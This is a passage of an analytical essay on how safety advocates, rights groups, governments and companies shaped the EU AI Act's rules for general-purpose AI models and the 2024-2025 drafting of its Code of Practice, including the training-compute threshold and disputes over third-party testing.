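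The profile also described FLI's links to Silicon Valley. Besides Musk, its donors included Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, known for his work in cryptocurrency. It had ties to effective altruism, and its outside advisers included Nick Bostrom, a prominent member of the Extropians' list in the 1990s. FLI's three-person Brussels team was nevertheless asking for notified bodies and CE marks, and for a wider ban on manipulative AI than the Commission had proposed. These requests would be surprising if libertarian views spread through money and personal connections.

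The evidence of FLI's influence is weaker than the profile's tone implies. Voss had included a version of FLI's proposal on default coverage in a draft opinion, as FLI itself pointed out, so Zenner was praising a group that his own office partly agreed with. Governments also helped put the subject on the agenda. Slovenia, which chaired the Council's negotiations in the second half of 2021, had already added an article on general-purpose systems, though that article excluded them from the rules. France, which chaired next, brought them under the rules when they served high-risk uses.

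Companies resisted. Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which chaired the negotiations in late 2022, that it saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI, according to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The text covered general-purpose systems, as FLI had wanted, but was less strict than FLI had sought. It applied some of the high-risk requirements but left the details for the Commission to settle later, and a provider could avoid the duties by stating in its instructions that customers must not use the system for high-risk purposes.

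### The demands of July 2023

ChatGPT changed the debate in the European Parliament, which had not yet agreed its position. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, suggested treating any system that could write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Parliament instead created a separate category for foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted by others to many tasks. Its text of 14 June required developers to identify and reduce the harm their models could foreseeably do to people's health, safety and rights, to the environment and to democratic institutions, and to involve independent experts in this work.

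In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) responded to both texts in *FLI Position Paper*. They objected to separate rules for foundation models because a company might avoid them by changing how it sold a system. They classified GPT-4 as a foundation model, but not Anthropic's Claude, which they described as available only as a stand-alone product. They wanted a single definition covering all general-purpose systems, including open-source ones. They also wanted it to cover systems that take actions or plan over long periods, citing chemists who had adapted a language model to synthesise molecules.

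They supported Parliament's proposed duties for developers and also proposed "know your customer" checks, an idea from banking. A provider would find out what its business customers planned to do with a system, check regularly that they kept to those plans, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a risk. Microsoft had already proposed a version of these checks, and OpenAI favoured such measures too. Providers would also have to build automatic logging into their systems so that customers could report failures to them.

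Brakel and Uuk wanted stricter certification than either the Council or Parliament had proposed. The Council's text let providers of general-purpose systems do their own conformity assessments. Parliament called for independent experts but not for official certification. Brakel and Uuk wanted accredited auditors to test each system for dangerous capabilities, possible use as a weapon and risks to society as a whole, and to approve it before anyone could deploy it. They wrote that trusting companies to "self-police" would not protect the public.

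They also wanted lawmakers to delete the Council's exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses, arguing that a large company could escape its duties by adding a sentence to its manual. They wanted the rules written into the Act itself, because they thought leaving them to later measures would cause delay, and enforced by a new, independent AI Office. Developers would tell the Office about planned releases while the systems were still in development, and approved researchers would get access to advanced models.

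This programme is prescriptive in every section, and anyone with a strong preference for light regulation is unlikely to have written it. Brakel and Uuk did appeal to commercial interests, but to argue for regulation, not to suggest that the market could replace it. They argued that strict rules had helped aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while traffic grew by about 5% a year, and that Europe could build a brand on trustworthy AI.

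The idea that advocates make an exception for catastrophe fits a little better, but it doesn't easily explain the rest of the paper. FLI also criticised Parliament for letting companies decide whether their own recruitment or credit-scoring systems posed a significant risk, which Brakel and Uuk called "a potential conflict of interest". Eighteen months earlier they had told effective altruists that FLI backed a statement on bias and discrimination by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of rights groups. Spending part of a position paper on ordinary high-risk systems suggests more commitment than signing an ally's statement, though FLI may also have wanted to keep its allies.

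### Rights groups wanted the models covered too

In April 2023, a few weeks after FLI's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, a group of researchers published their own brief on general-purpose AI and the Act. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West led the work. Both were at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies that make it. Timnit Gebru, whose criticism of the safety field's ideology is described above in the account of TESCREAL, was a co-author. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief.

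The brief agreed closely with FLI on coverage and on who should be responsible for a model, although the two sides disagreed strongly about whether AI might destroy humanity. It called for a broad definition, not one limited to chatbots, and described the Council's as a good example. It called for duties at the development stage, because customers cannot correct faults in a model's data or design. It also called the standard legal disclaimer a "dangerous loophole", three months before Brakel and Uuk asked lawmakers to remove it.

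Their reasons differed. The AI Now paper relied on harms that had already happened and on the power of large companies, which could profit from downstream applications while avoiding responsibility for them. FLI made both points but also pointed to future capabilities that developers could not predict. In the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, the foundation's president, Mark Surman, urged people to concentrate on regulation instead of "being distracted by hype".

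The remedies also differed, with the safety advocates asking for more formal controls. FLI wanted auditors to test models against a range of benchmarks and issue certificates. The AI Now brief warned that narrow evaluation methods could become a box-ticking exercise, since researchers still disagreed about how to evaluate these models. It called for wide consultation, including with civil society, before the law endorsed any method. Kak also called for the Act to treat general-purpose models as high-risk, which would have subjected them to a long list of requirements. AI Now was therefore asking for strict rules too, but it had less confidence than FLI that a test could show a model to be safe.

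FLI's demand that the Act cover general-purpose models is weak evidence of where its politics came from, because people with no connection to transhumanism, including some who had criticised it for years, asked for the same coverage. FLI's demand for certification before release is stronger evidence, because it could have joined the broad coalition without making that demand.

Rights advocates also suspected that talk of extinction helped the companies. *Byte by byte*, a 2023 report by the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, argued that such talk gave executives access to politicians and let them make voluntary commitments about a distant future while ignoring present harms. Yet the report relied on research by The Future Society, a safety group, for its account of the risks of the most advanced models.

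### November 2023

In November 2023, three governments proposed a lenient alternative to the strict rules that safety advocates wanted, and it had a good chance of becoming law. Until then, advocates had been able to ask for strict rules without having to reject such an alternative.

By October the negotiators were working on a tiered approach. All foundation models would have some duties, and a top tier of "very capable" models would have more, possibly including regular outside vetting. The Future Society estimated that about ten providers would be in the top tier. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports that the three EU institutions had already agreed on tiers before the three governments objected. The governments opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Under the Council's voting rules, four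 countries with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy had nearly half the population, so they needed only one ally.

Italy, France and Germany explained their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper", an informal document that governments circulate during negotiations. They argued that the Act regulates applications rather than the technology itself, and that the inherent risks lie in the applications. For foundation models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposed both "un-tested norms" and tiered rules.

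The mandatory part was a model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, limits, intended use and test results. A governance body could help write guidelines and check that developers followed them. Companies could report breaches to it, and the authority would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them later, after a further assessment, if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements without correcting the problem.

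Their opposition to tiers is surprising, because tiers would have spared small European companies. The Decoder reported the governments' concern that a code binding only the largest providers, mainly American ones, could reduce trust in smaller European firms. Certifying only the biggest models as responsible might give their providers a commercial advantage. This worry is reasonable, but requiring little of every provider seems unlikely to make customers trust any of them.

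Domestic industry also mattered. France had great hopes for Mistral AI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Mistral had 18 employees and had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, wrote that the proposed rules effectively prohibited European language models. He had also helped organise an open letter in which 150 companies warned of disproportionate costs and legal risks.

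Trade associations made a more general case. In September, 15 of them, led by CCIA Europe, had urged negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of general-purpose models. In DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023), six associations argued that terms such as "high impact" had no clear link to the risk of an actual product. They wanted any technical measure to be based on scientific consensus, and complained that lawmakers had added copyright duties late without assessing their effects. Google compared the top tier to inspecting how a car is made instead of crash-testing it.

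The associations were right that capability is a poor measure of risk, since a powerful model used carefully may do less harm than a weak one in a badly designed benefits system. But regulating applications alone works only if each serious risk belongs to an application that a regulator can identify, and the risk of a model helping with malware or pathogens does not. Google's analogy supports rules for the model itself, because a crash test checks the car before anyone has decided where to drive it.

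The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered the three governments in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023). OpenAI charged customers for access to its models, so it was treating them as products. Some people compared general-purpose AI to a hammer, whose maker cannot stop anyone from using it as a weapon. FLI replied that the same reasoning leads to the slogan "guns don't kill people", and that controls on making and distributing a technology can still reduce deaths.

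FLI then criticized the two proposed instruments, a voluntary code and model cards. It argued that companies can ignore a voluntary code or interpret it as they like, and that the Commission had been unable to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's code on disinformation. Model cards had existed since 2019, many developers already published them, and they relied on the developers' own assessments. FLI wanted compulsory testing by both the company and outsiders. It exaggerated when it said that the three governments wanted to exempt foundation models "entirely". They had proposed compulsory model cards and possible penalties later, though a company could have complied with little effort.

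The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also made the argument to more than 41,000 newsletter subscribers in an issue titled *Save the EU AI Act*. ControlAI ran a campaign in November and December. Both groups worked alongside people who cared little about extinction. The European Digital SME Alliance, which FLI cited as representing 45,000 businesses, argued that application developers would otherwise carry most of the burden.

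This episode is the hardest for the inheritance claim to explain. Self-regulation, with disclosure and a threat of later penalties, is close to what a moderate libertarian would design. Three large governments supported it, so an advocate could have accepted it without looking eccentric in Brussels. FLI and ControlAI opposed it instead. Adaptation does not explain this very well either, because Brussels now had two respectable positions to adapt to. The two groups may have been defending the top tier because it dealt with catastrophe, as the exception explanation predicts.

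### Did the campaign work?

ControlAI says in *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* that it "defeated" the exemption. The final deal of December 2023 did include binding rules for these models. But ControlAI's only evidence that it caused this is the order of events, and several other factors probably mattered more.

Parliament had voted for rules on foundation models in June 2023, long before the campaign, and its negotiators had shown that they would walk out of talks over them. With European elections due in June 2024, governments that wanted an Act had to settle the dispute soon. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes the stricter rules for "high-impact" models as a joint proposal of Parliament and Spain, which was chairing the Council's negotiations. The governments were therefore divided before any campaigner intervened.

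Industry was divided too. In a position paper dated 13 October, obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft asked for the Act to focus on the most capable category of foundation models. Google wanted the top tier removed. The final law was closer to Microsoft's request than to Google's, and ControlAI probably did not persuade Microsoft to take its position.

Companies also had far more access than campaigners. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 84 with industry and trade associations and 12 with civil society. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own suggested wording for dozens of provisions. Public pressure may still have helped by making it embarrassing for governments to drop the rules. I think the campaigns played a supporting part at most, since Parliament had both the motive and the power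 to hold out without them.

The safety field's influence is easier to see in the use of training computation to identify highly capable models. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the idea came from the "Center for AI Governance", apparently the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in the safety field. A prominent July 2023 paper had also suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations for potentially dangerous models. Negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26 and chose 10^25.

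### Articles 51 to 55

The agreed rules have two levels. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on training and testing, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models have systemic risk. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, with the same exception for open-source models.

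Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total.

Training computation can be estimated from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model is trained on. For each token, the computer runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations.

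Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the law presumes that the model has systemic risk. With 4 trillion tokens, the same model would need 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. If the threshold had been 10^26, as suggested in July 2023, even the full training run would have fallen below it. A threshold of 10^21, the bottom of the range that negotiators discussed, would have covered a model with a billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, which a university could afford to train.

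The formula is an approximation. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Because the total is "cumulative", it includes later training that improves the model before release. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) have an annex on calculating training compute.

A company has to reserve hardware before it trains a model, so it can roughly predict the total computation in advance. This allows the Act to require early notice. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. The provider can then try to show that the model has particular characteristics that mean it poses no systemic risk. The Commission publishes a list of models that do pose systemic risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

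Computation is an imperfect proxy for capability. Developers had already shown that smaller models with more and better data could outperform larger ones, so any fixed threshold would gradually miss more of the capable models. Lawmakers knew this, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* calls the threshold "initial" and says that it should change with the technology. The Commission can amend it, and by May 2026 its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* described the threshold as under review. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, such as the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set. A model that reaches at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

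Article 55 adds four duties, backed by fines, for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use (*EU AI Act*). They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, which matters because anyone who steals a model can run it without its owner's safeguards.

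The Act met only some of FLI's requests. Developers have duties whatever their customers do, and they cannot remove those duties with a disclaimer. But providers evaluate their own models, no notified body certifies them before release, and the Act does not require the customer checks that FLI proposed. The AI Office is part of the Commission, not the independent body that FLI wanted. The AI Now authors got documentation requirements for all models, but the definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A bias that small and large models share may therefore fall outside Article 55, however many people it affects.

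Much also depended on how the Commission would read the four duties. Under *Article 55*, a provider is presumed to meet those duties as far as it follows a harmonised standard that covers them. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. In December 2023 neither a standard nor a code of practice existed for these duties, so nobody yet knew how many tests a company would have to run, or what it would have to do if its model failed them.

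## Drafting the Code of Practice, September 2024 to July 2025

Lawmakers chose a code of practice to fill in Article 55 as a compromise after the 2023 dispute. In *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation*, Zenner and Kutterer trace the idea to Thierry Breton, then a European commissioner, who borrowed it from the EU's 2022 code on disinformation. Zenner is the parliamentary adviser who had called FLI's team pragmatic, and Cornelia Kutterer is a consultant who also advised SaferAI. Many auditors thought companies had promised only the minimum in the first disinformation code, in 2018. The Commission then pressed the companies to do better, brought in civil society and made participants appoint an independent academic as chair.

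The Code gave safety advocates a second chance to secure measures they had failed to get into the Act, although companies could refuse to sign the Code.

### Who wrote the drafts

The AI Office opened the process in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people from model providers, other companies, universities and civil society. They could join four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three covered only systemic risk: how to identify and assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should manage it internally. The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. They published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Participants had about two weeks to comment on the first draft, which received 354 responses. The second received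 336.

Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. The European Commission justified these by calling providers the main addressees of the Code, and it promised to share the minutes with all participants. Zenner and Kutterer had expected companies to dominate the drafting as a result. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, found the arrangement understandable but complained that civil society did not get the same treatment. Uuk's organisation, FLI, took part in the drafting. The chairs did, however, hold a workshop with civil society organisations, for which the consumer federation BEUC thanked them in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

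The chairs mattered most because they drafted the code. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024) gives their biographies. Matthias Samwald, who works on AI and medicine at the Medical University of Vienna, led the group on risk assessment. One of his vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi, was an Oxford researcher on standards for the most advanced models who had earlier studied algorithmic bias. The other, Alexander Zacherl, had worked at DeepMind and then helped build the technical team of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

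Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical mitigation. One of his vice-chairs was Daniel Privitera, founder of the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin, and lead writer of an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The other was Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Cambridge doctoral student who had co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute while advising a British minister. Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament and the author of *The Tech Coup*, led the group on companies' internal governance. Her vice-chairs were Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student in technical AI governance, and Markus Anderljung, a former deputy director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

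Five of these nine people clearly came from the safety community: Bengio, Privitera, Zacherl, Rajkumar and Anderljung. Samwald, Ziosi and Reuel are borderline, since they studied the safety or governance of advanced models but had no comparable affiliation. Schaake came from European politics. None of the four people in charge of transparency and copyright had a safety background, so the safety community led only the work on catastrophic risk.

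Anderljung's old employer has a close institutional link to the Extropians' mailing list, but he and two of the others had worked for the British government. People who leave a technology company or a university to help a state test AI models are unlikely to share Max More's contempt for "self-proclaimed experts" in government. They are not a random sample of the field, though, because the AI Office chose them from people who had volunteered to write rules, and a safety researcher who disliked regulation would probably not have applied.

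### Testing by outsiders

Lawmakers had rejected FLI's call for outside certification before release, but Article 55 left open who should test a model. That question became one of the most contentious in the drafting.

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), providers of models with systemic risk would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The chairs did not define "sufficient". They asked participants when outside assessment would be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and who would be a suitable evaluator in such a young industry.

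Companies objected strongly. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), providers argued that the supply of evaluators was still immature, that outside assessment could be needlessly burdensome, and that the measure might in effect become pre-approval. The last concern had some basis, given what FLI had asked for. Other participants wanted stricter testing than the chairs had proposed.

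The chairs narrowed the duty in December. A provider would need outside assessors for a risk only if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own tests and explain why. A provider could also ignore an assessor's recommendations if it recorded the disagreement in its report on the model.

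The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was stricter in some ways. From 2 November 2025, a provider would need independent assessors for every systemic risk it had identified, unless the model was safely derived from an existing one or at least as safe as one already on the market. To count as at least as safe, a model could not create a foreseeable new route to systemic harm, score higher than the older model on any relevant test, or have extra capabilities. A company could probably release a smaller, cheaper version of last year's model without outside assessment, but the exemption would not apply to its next flagship if that model scored higher on a single test of hacking skill. Most new flagship models are more capable than their predecessors, so the exemption would mainly have helped minor releases.

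The Code still had gaps. A provider could compare its new model with any that had reached the market before 2 May 2025, even if nobody had assessed the older model under the Code. Providers chose their own assessors and could reject any who would not protect trade secrets, though assessors had to be financially independent of them. A provider that found no assessor despite its best efforts, including a public call lasting at least two weeks, could go ahead without one if it allowed for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

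Civil society groups disagreed about whether the March draft was progress. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the chairs had considerably weakened the Code since November, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. WITNESS, a human rights group, objected in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to a "retreat from default third-party evaluation". Both positions are defensible, because the March draft was stricter than December's but had more exceptions than November's. However, the November draft was so vague that a company might have met it with very little testing.

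The industry's case against mandatory external testing is clearest in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register. The lobbyists pointed to Recital 114, part of the Act's preamble, which mentions both internal and external testing, and concluded that the Code could not require external testing. They also said that few outsiders could assess these models and that nobody yet knew how to be sure an external test was valid.

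The lobbyists instead wanted the Code merely to encourage outside assessment, and only when a model posed additional risk, the provider lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available. In December, either additional risk or a lack of expertise had been enough to make outside assessment mandatory. A leading developer with a large testing team would never have met both conditions.

In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025), Lisa Soder of interface, a European think tank on technology policy, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society called for third-party assessment by default. They would have exempted a provider only if it had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. A model's similarity to an older one would not have been grounds for exemption.

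Advocates of outside assessment argued that scandals such as Enron, Wirecard and Boeing showed how profit can corrupt a company's checks on itself, and that tests of AI models are especially vulnerable because the tester has so much freedom in choosing the method. EU law already required outside assessment of syringes and boilers, and the largest online platforms had to undergo it every year. Soder and Oueslati added that a carmaker is powerful enough to demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small European company that builds on a large American model must accept the provider's terms or go without the model. They argued that a general requirement for outside assessment would give the small company evidence it could not obtain by bargaining.

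The two sides agreed that there were too few assessors but drew opposite conclusions. The companies saw the shortage as a reason not to require outside assessment, while Soder and Oueslati thought it would persist until assessors could count on having customers. The chairs compromised with a grace period until November 2025, which left only a few months to train people who can test a model for bioweapons risks.

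Soder and Oueslati wanted private assessors to compete for this work, somewhat as in Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets. But their proposal was much closer to how the EU regulates boilers, because the Code would set the rules, the AI Office would accredit the assessors, and governments would help pay to build up the market. Oueslati wanted more than the chairs had proposed in any of their drafts. An advocate seeking the lightest rules on offer could have accepted the December draft or supported the lobbyists.

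### The risks that became optional

The drafts had a main list of risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model had to assess, along with others that providers could or should consider. The chairs changed both lists as they went along:

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Main list | Main list | Main list |
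| Loss of control over AI | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Manipulation | Main list | Main list | Main list |
| Large-scale discrimination | Main list | Main list | Optional |
| Large-scale privacy violations | Optional | To be considered | Optional |
| Child sexual abuse material | Open question | To be considered | Optional |

Successive drafts also gave less attention to disinformation. Meyer (2025) notes in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* that the November draft explicitly listed it under manipulation, while the December draft mentioned only election interference and similar campaigns. By March, considering risks to democratic processes was optional.

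The chairs said they had limited the main list to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought other rules dealt with them better, including data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems. The Act's narrow definition of systemic risk supports their decision, since older and weaker models can discriminate too.

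Rights groups replied that the Act's preamble supports the opposite reading. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, cites Recital 110, which lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the risks that international approaches recognize. It also cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which includes privacy and the environment among systemic risks. Privitera, one of the Code's vice-chairs, was the lead writer of that report series. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the chairs had the stronger argument on the definition alone.

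The eight lawmakers who protested to Virkkunen on 25 March 2025 disagreed with that reading. They argued that the chairs had confused two steps. Advanced capabilities determine which models fall under the strict rules, but the provider of such a model must then assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The signatories were Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for Spain, and seven current or former members of the European Parliament, from Voss's conservatives to the Greens. Advocacy groups could not have signed the letter, so it is evidence of what lawmakers thought they had agreed, but not evidence about safety advocates.

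Benifei, the first to sign the letter, suspected American pressure and told Meyer it would be naive to think such changes could satisfy the Trump administration. He had met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and left optimistic that they would reconsider.

Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and CDT Europe, signed the joint letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They called on Virkkunen to put fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on the main list, and described the March changes as radical. That is true of discrimination, but child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had never been on the main list, and the December draft had only committed providers to consider them.

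The signatories also saw that the change would weaken outside testing, because assessors would examine only the risks the provider had identified. A provider that left discrimination off its list would not have to let anyone else check for it either.

The signatories also addressed the chairs' argument that the draft made compliance easy because it followed what many companies already did. They said that only one of the company safety frameworks the chairs had cited made a serious attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material. Meta's and Google's frameworks omitted bias and discrimination. This supports the view that the Code mostly turned existing company practice into law, at least for the list of risks. By March, the main list looked more like what the companies already tested for.

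Two safety groups, The Future Society and Pour Demain, signed the letter. FLI, SaferAI, CeSIA and ControlAI did not. The two signatures suggest that at least some safety advocates care about regulating more than catastrophic risks. The March draft still had cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control on its main list, so a group concerned only with catastrophe could have left the rights organisations to object alone. The two groups may also have had a tactical reason to sign. They needed allies on external testing, which the letter also defended, and those allies would expect support in return.

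The missing signatures are harder to interpret. FLI had shown some concern about ordinary harms in its 2023 position paper. It may have preferred to make its case in the working groups, or nobody may have asked it to sign. In their July article, Caroli and Uuk cited the concerns of lawmakers and civil society as evidence that companies had already weakened the Code. They did not ask the Commission to restore the rights risks, but their article was mainly about delay.

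Company pressure and the Act's narrow definition explain the changes better than the idea that the chairs, a group dominated by safety researchers, sacrificed rights to protect their own priorities. The same chairs had put discrimination on the main list in November and kept it there in December. Companies were pressing for a shorter list, and the lobbying paper *Key Considerations* called for manipulation to become optional too, on the grounds that it depends on how a company builds a model into a product. The signatories of the civil society letter themselves blamed "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

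### The June letter to von der Leyen

The chairs had meant to finish the Code by 2 May 2025, but in June the Commission was still talking to companies, and Meta had already announced in February that it would not sign. On 25 June, more than 40 people and organisations wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, urging it to resist pressure to weaken the Code. The signatories included two Nobel laureates, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu, as well as the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

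According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, they wanted mandatory third-party testing for models with systemic risk, so that commercial pressure to release quickly could not distort the results. They also wanted a procedure for updating the Code, with emergency amendments if a large-scale threat was imminent. Finally, they wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole AI Office to 200, matching the team that enforces the Digital Services Act. The Office was still well short of both figures in 2026.

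The signatories' request for more staff suggests that they thought officials could judge technology. They also wanted the Commission to recruit international experts in AI safety and security, which would have answered part of More's objection that officials know too little.

The letter is weaker evidence about the safety field, though, than its famous names suggest. One signatory, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), works mainly on rights and democracy. Another, ALLAI president Catelijne Muller, defended the rules in ALLAI's *Open Letter* (2025) as protection against discrimination, child exploitation and mass surveillance. Among the signatories, Hinton and Russell most clearly represent concern about catastrophe.

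It is also unclear whether the signatories jointly defended fundamental rights. CADE reports that the coalition criticised the March draft for making rights assessments optional. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* attributes that criticism to CAIDP itself and a different one to the coalition, that weaker rules would shift the burden of compliance to start-ups and smaller companies. CAIDP signed the letter, so its account is probably more reliable. The letter is therefore good evidence that prominent safety advocates wanted mandatory testing and a larger regulator, but not that they also defended fundamental rights.

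The signatories also told von der Leyen that most of the obligations would affect only five to fifteen companies and overlapped with what the industry already did. Caroli and Uuk made the same argument two weeks later, noting that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, had itself said that the Code largely matched industry best practice. Campaigners had reason to stress this when answering complaints about the burden, but it would have been an odd argument for mandatory third-party testing, which the companies were fighting because it went beyond their usual practice.

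### A standard of care that insurers can use

Five days after the letter, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued for a strong Code in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, and their argument relied on courts and markets as well as regulators. Paul Nemitz had recently retired from the Commission, where he had been the director responsible for fundamental rights. He and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few large American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. They also thought it judged the Code's success by whether companies signed it, which let a company extract concessions by threatening not to sign.

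Nemitz and Oueslati argued that companies would lose more than the Commission if they stayed out of the Code. A company that does not sign must spend time and money showing that its own methods are as effective as the Code's. They saw a larger risk in American courts, where someone who suffers harm can sue for negligence and the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. Reasonable care is hard to define for a new technology, but a detailed Code, written with the industry and 1,000 others, would supply a benchmark. They argued that a company that ignored it could look negligent, and that judges would eventually award punitive damages.

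The claim about punitive damages is the weakest part of the argument. American courts usually reserve them for conduct much worse than carelessness, and no American judge has to treat a European code as the measure of reasonable care. A more modest version of the argument is persuasive, because a claimant's lawyer would certainly want to tell a jury that the defendant's competitors had all adopted a safeguard the defendant rejected. The Code would also protect companies that followed it, which is presumably why the signatories of the June letter said it would reduce liability.

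Nemitz and Oueslati then claimed that a standard of care would make the risks of general-purpose models insurable. They did not explain the mechanism, but a simple example shows how it could work. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a €500 million claim, and a careless developer has a 4% chance. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, fair premiums would be €5 million and €20 million. If the insurer cannot tell the two apart, it has to charge both roughly the average, €12.5 million. The careful developer may decide this is too much and go uninsured, leaving the insurer with only the careless one.

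If there is a recognised standard, the insurer can ask whether a company meets it and price the policy accordingly. The careless developer could then save €15 million a year by becoming careful. But the insurer needs reliable evidence of who meets the standard, so the argument is stronger if outsiders do the testing rather than the companies themselves.

The scheme works best for harms that are fairly common and not too large, such as those caused by a model's dangerous medical advice. Insurers have no past claims from which to estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, and the losses could exceed everything they own. Soares faced the same difficulty with extinction. The Code could help an insurer judge how careful a developer is, but it could not make the worst catastrophes insurable.

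The argument combines prescriptive rules with market-friendly instruments. Nemitz and Oueslati started with an official standard and expected private lawsuits and insurance to reinforce it, whereas Soares started with insurance and fell back on the state. Nothing suggests that libertarian ideas led Nemitz and Oueslati to include lawsuits and insurance, although a libertarian could like that part of their argument. Nemitz had spent his career in European institutions, and companies and officials who worried about competitiveness were more likely to listen to an argument about growth and insurance than to one about extinction.

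They also wanted the Commission to act if the companies refused to sign. They reminded it that it could adopt the Code without any signatures, possibly in a stricter version, and make it the official way to show compliance throughout the EU. The Commission kept the final Code voluntary.

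## What the finished Code requires and how much it prescribes

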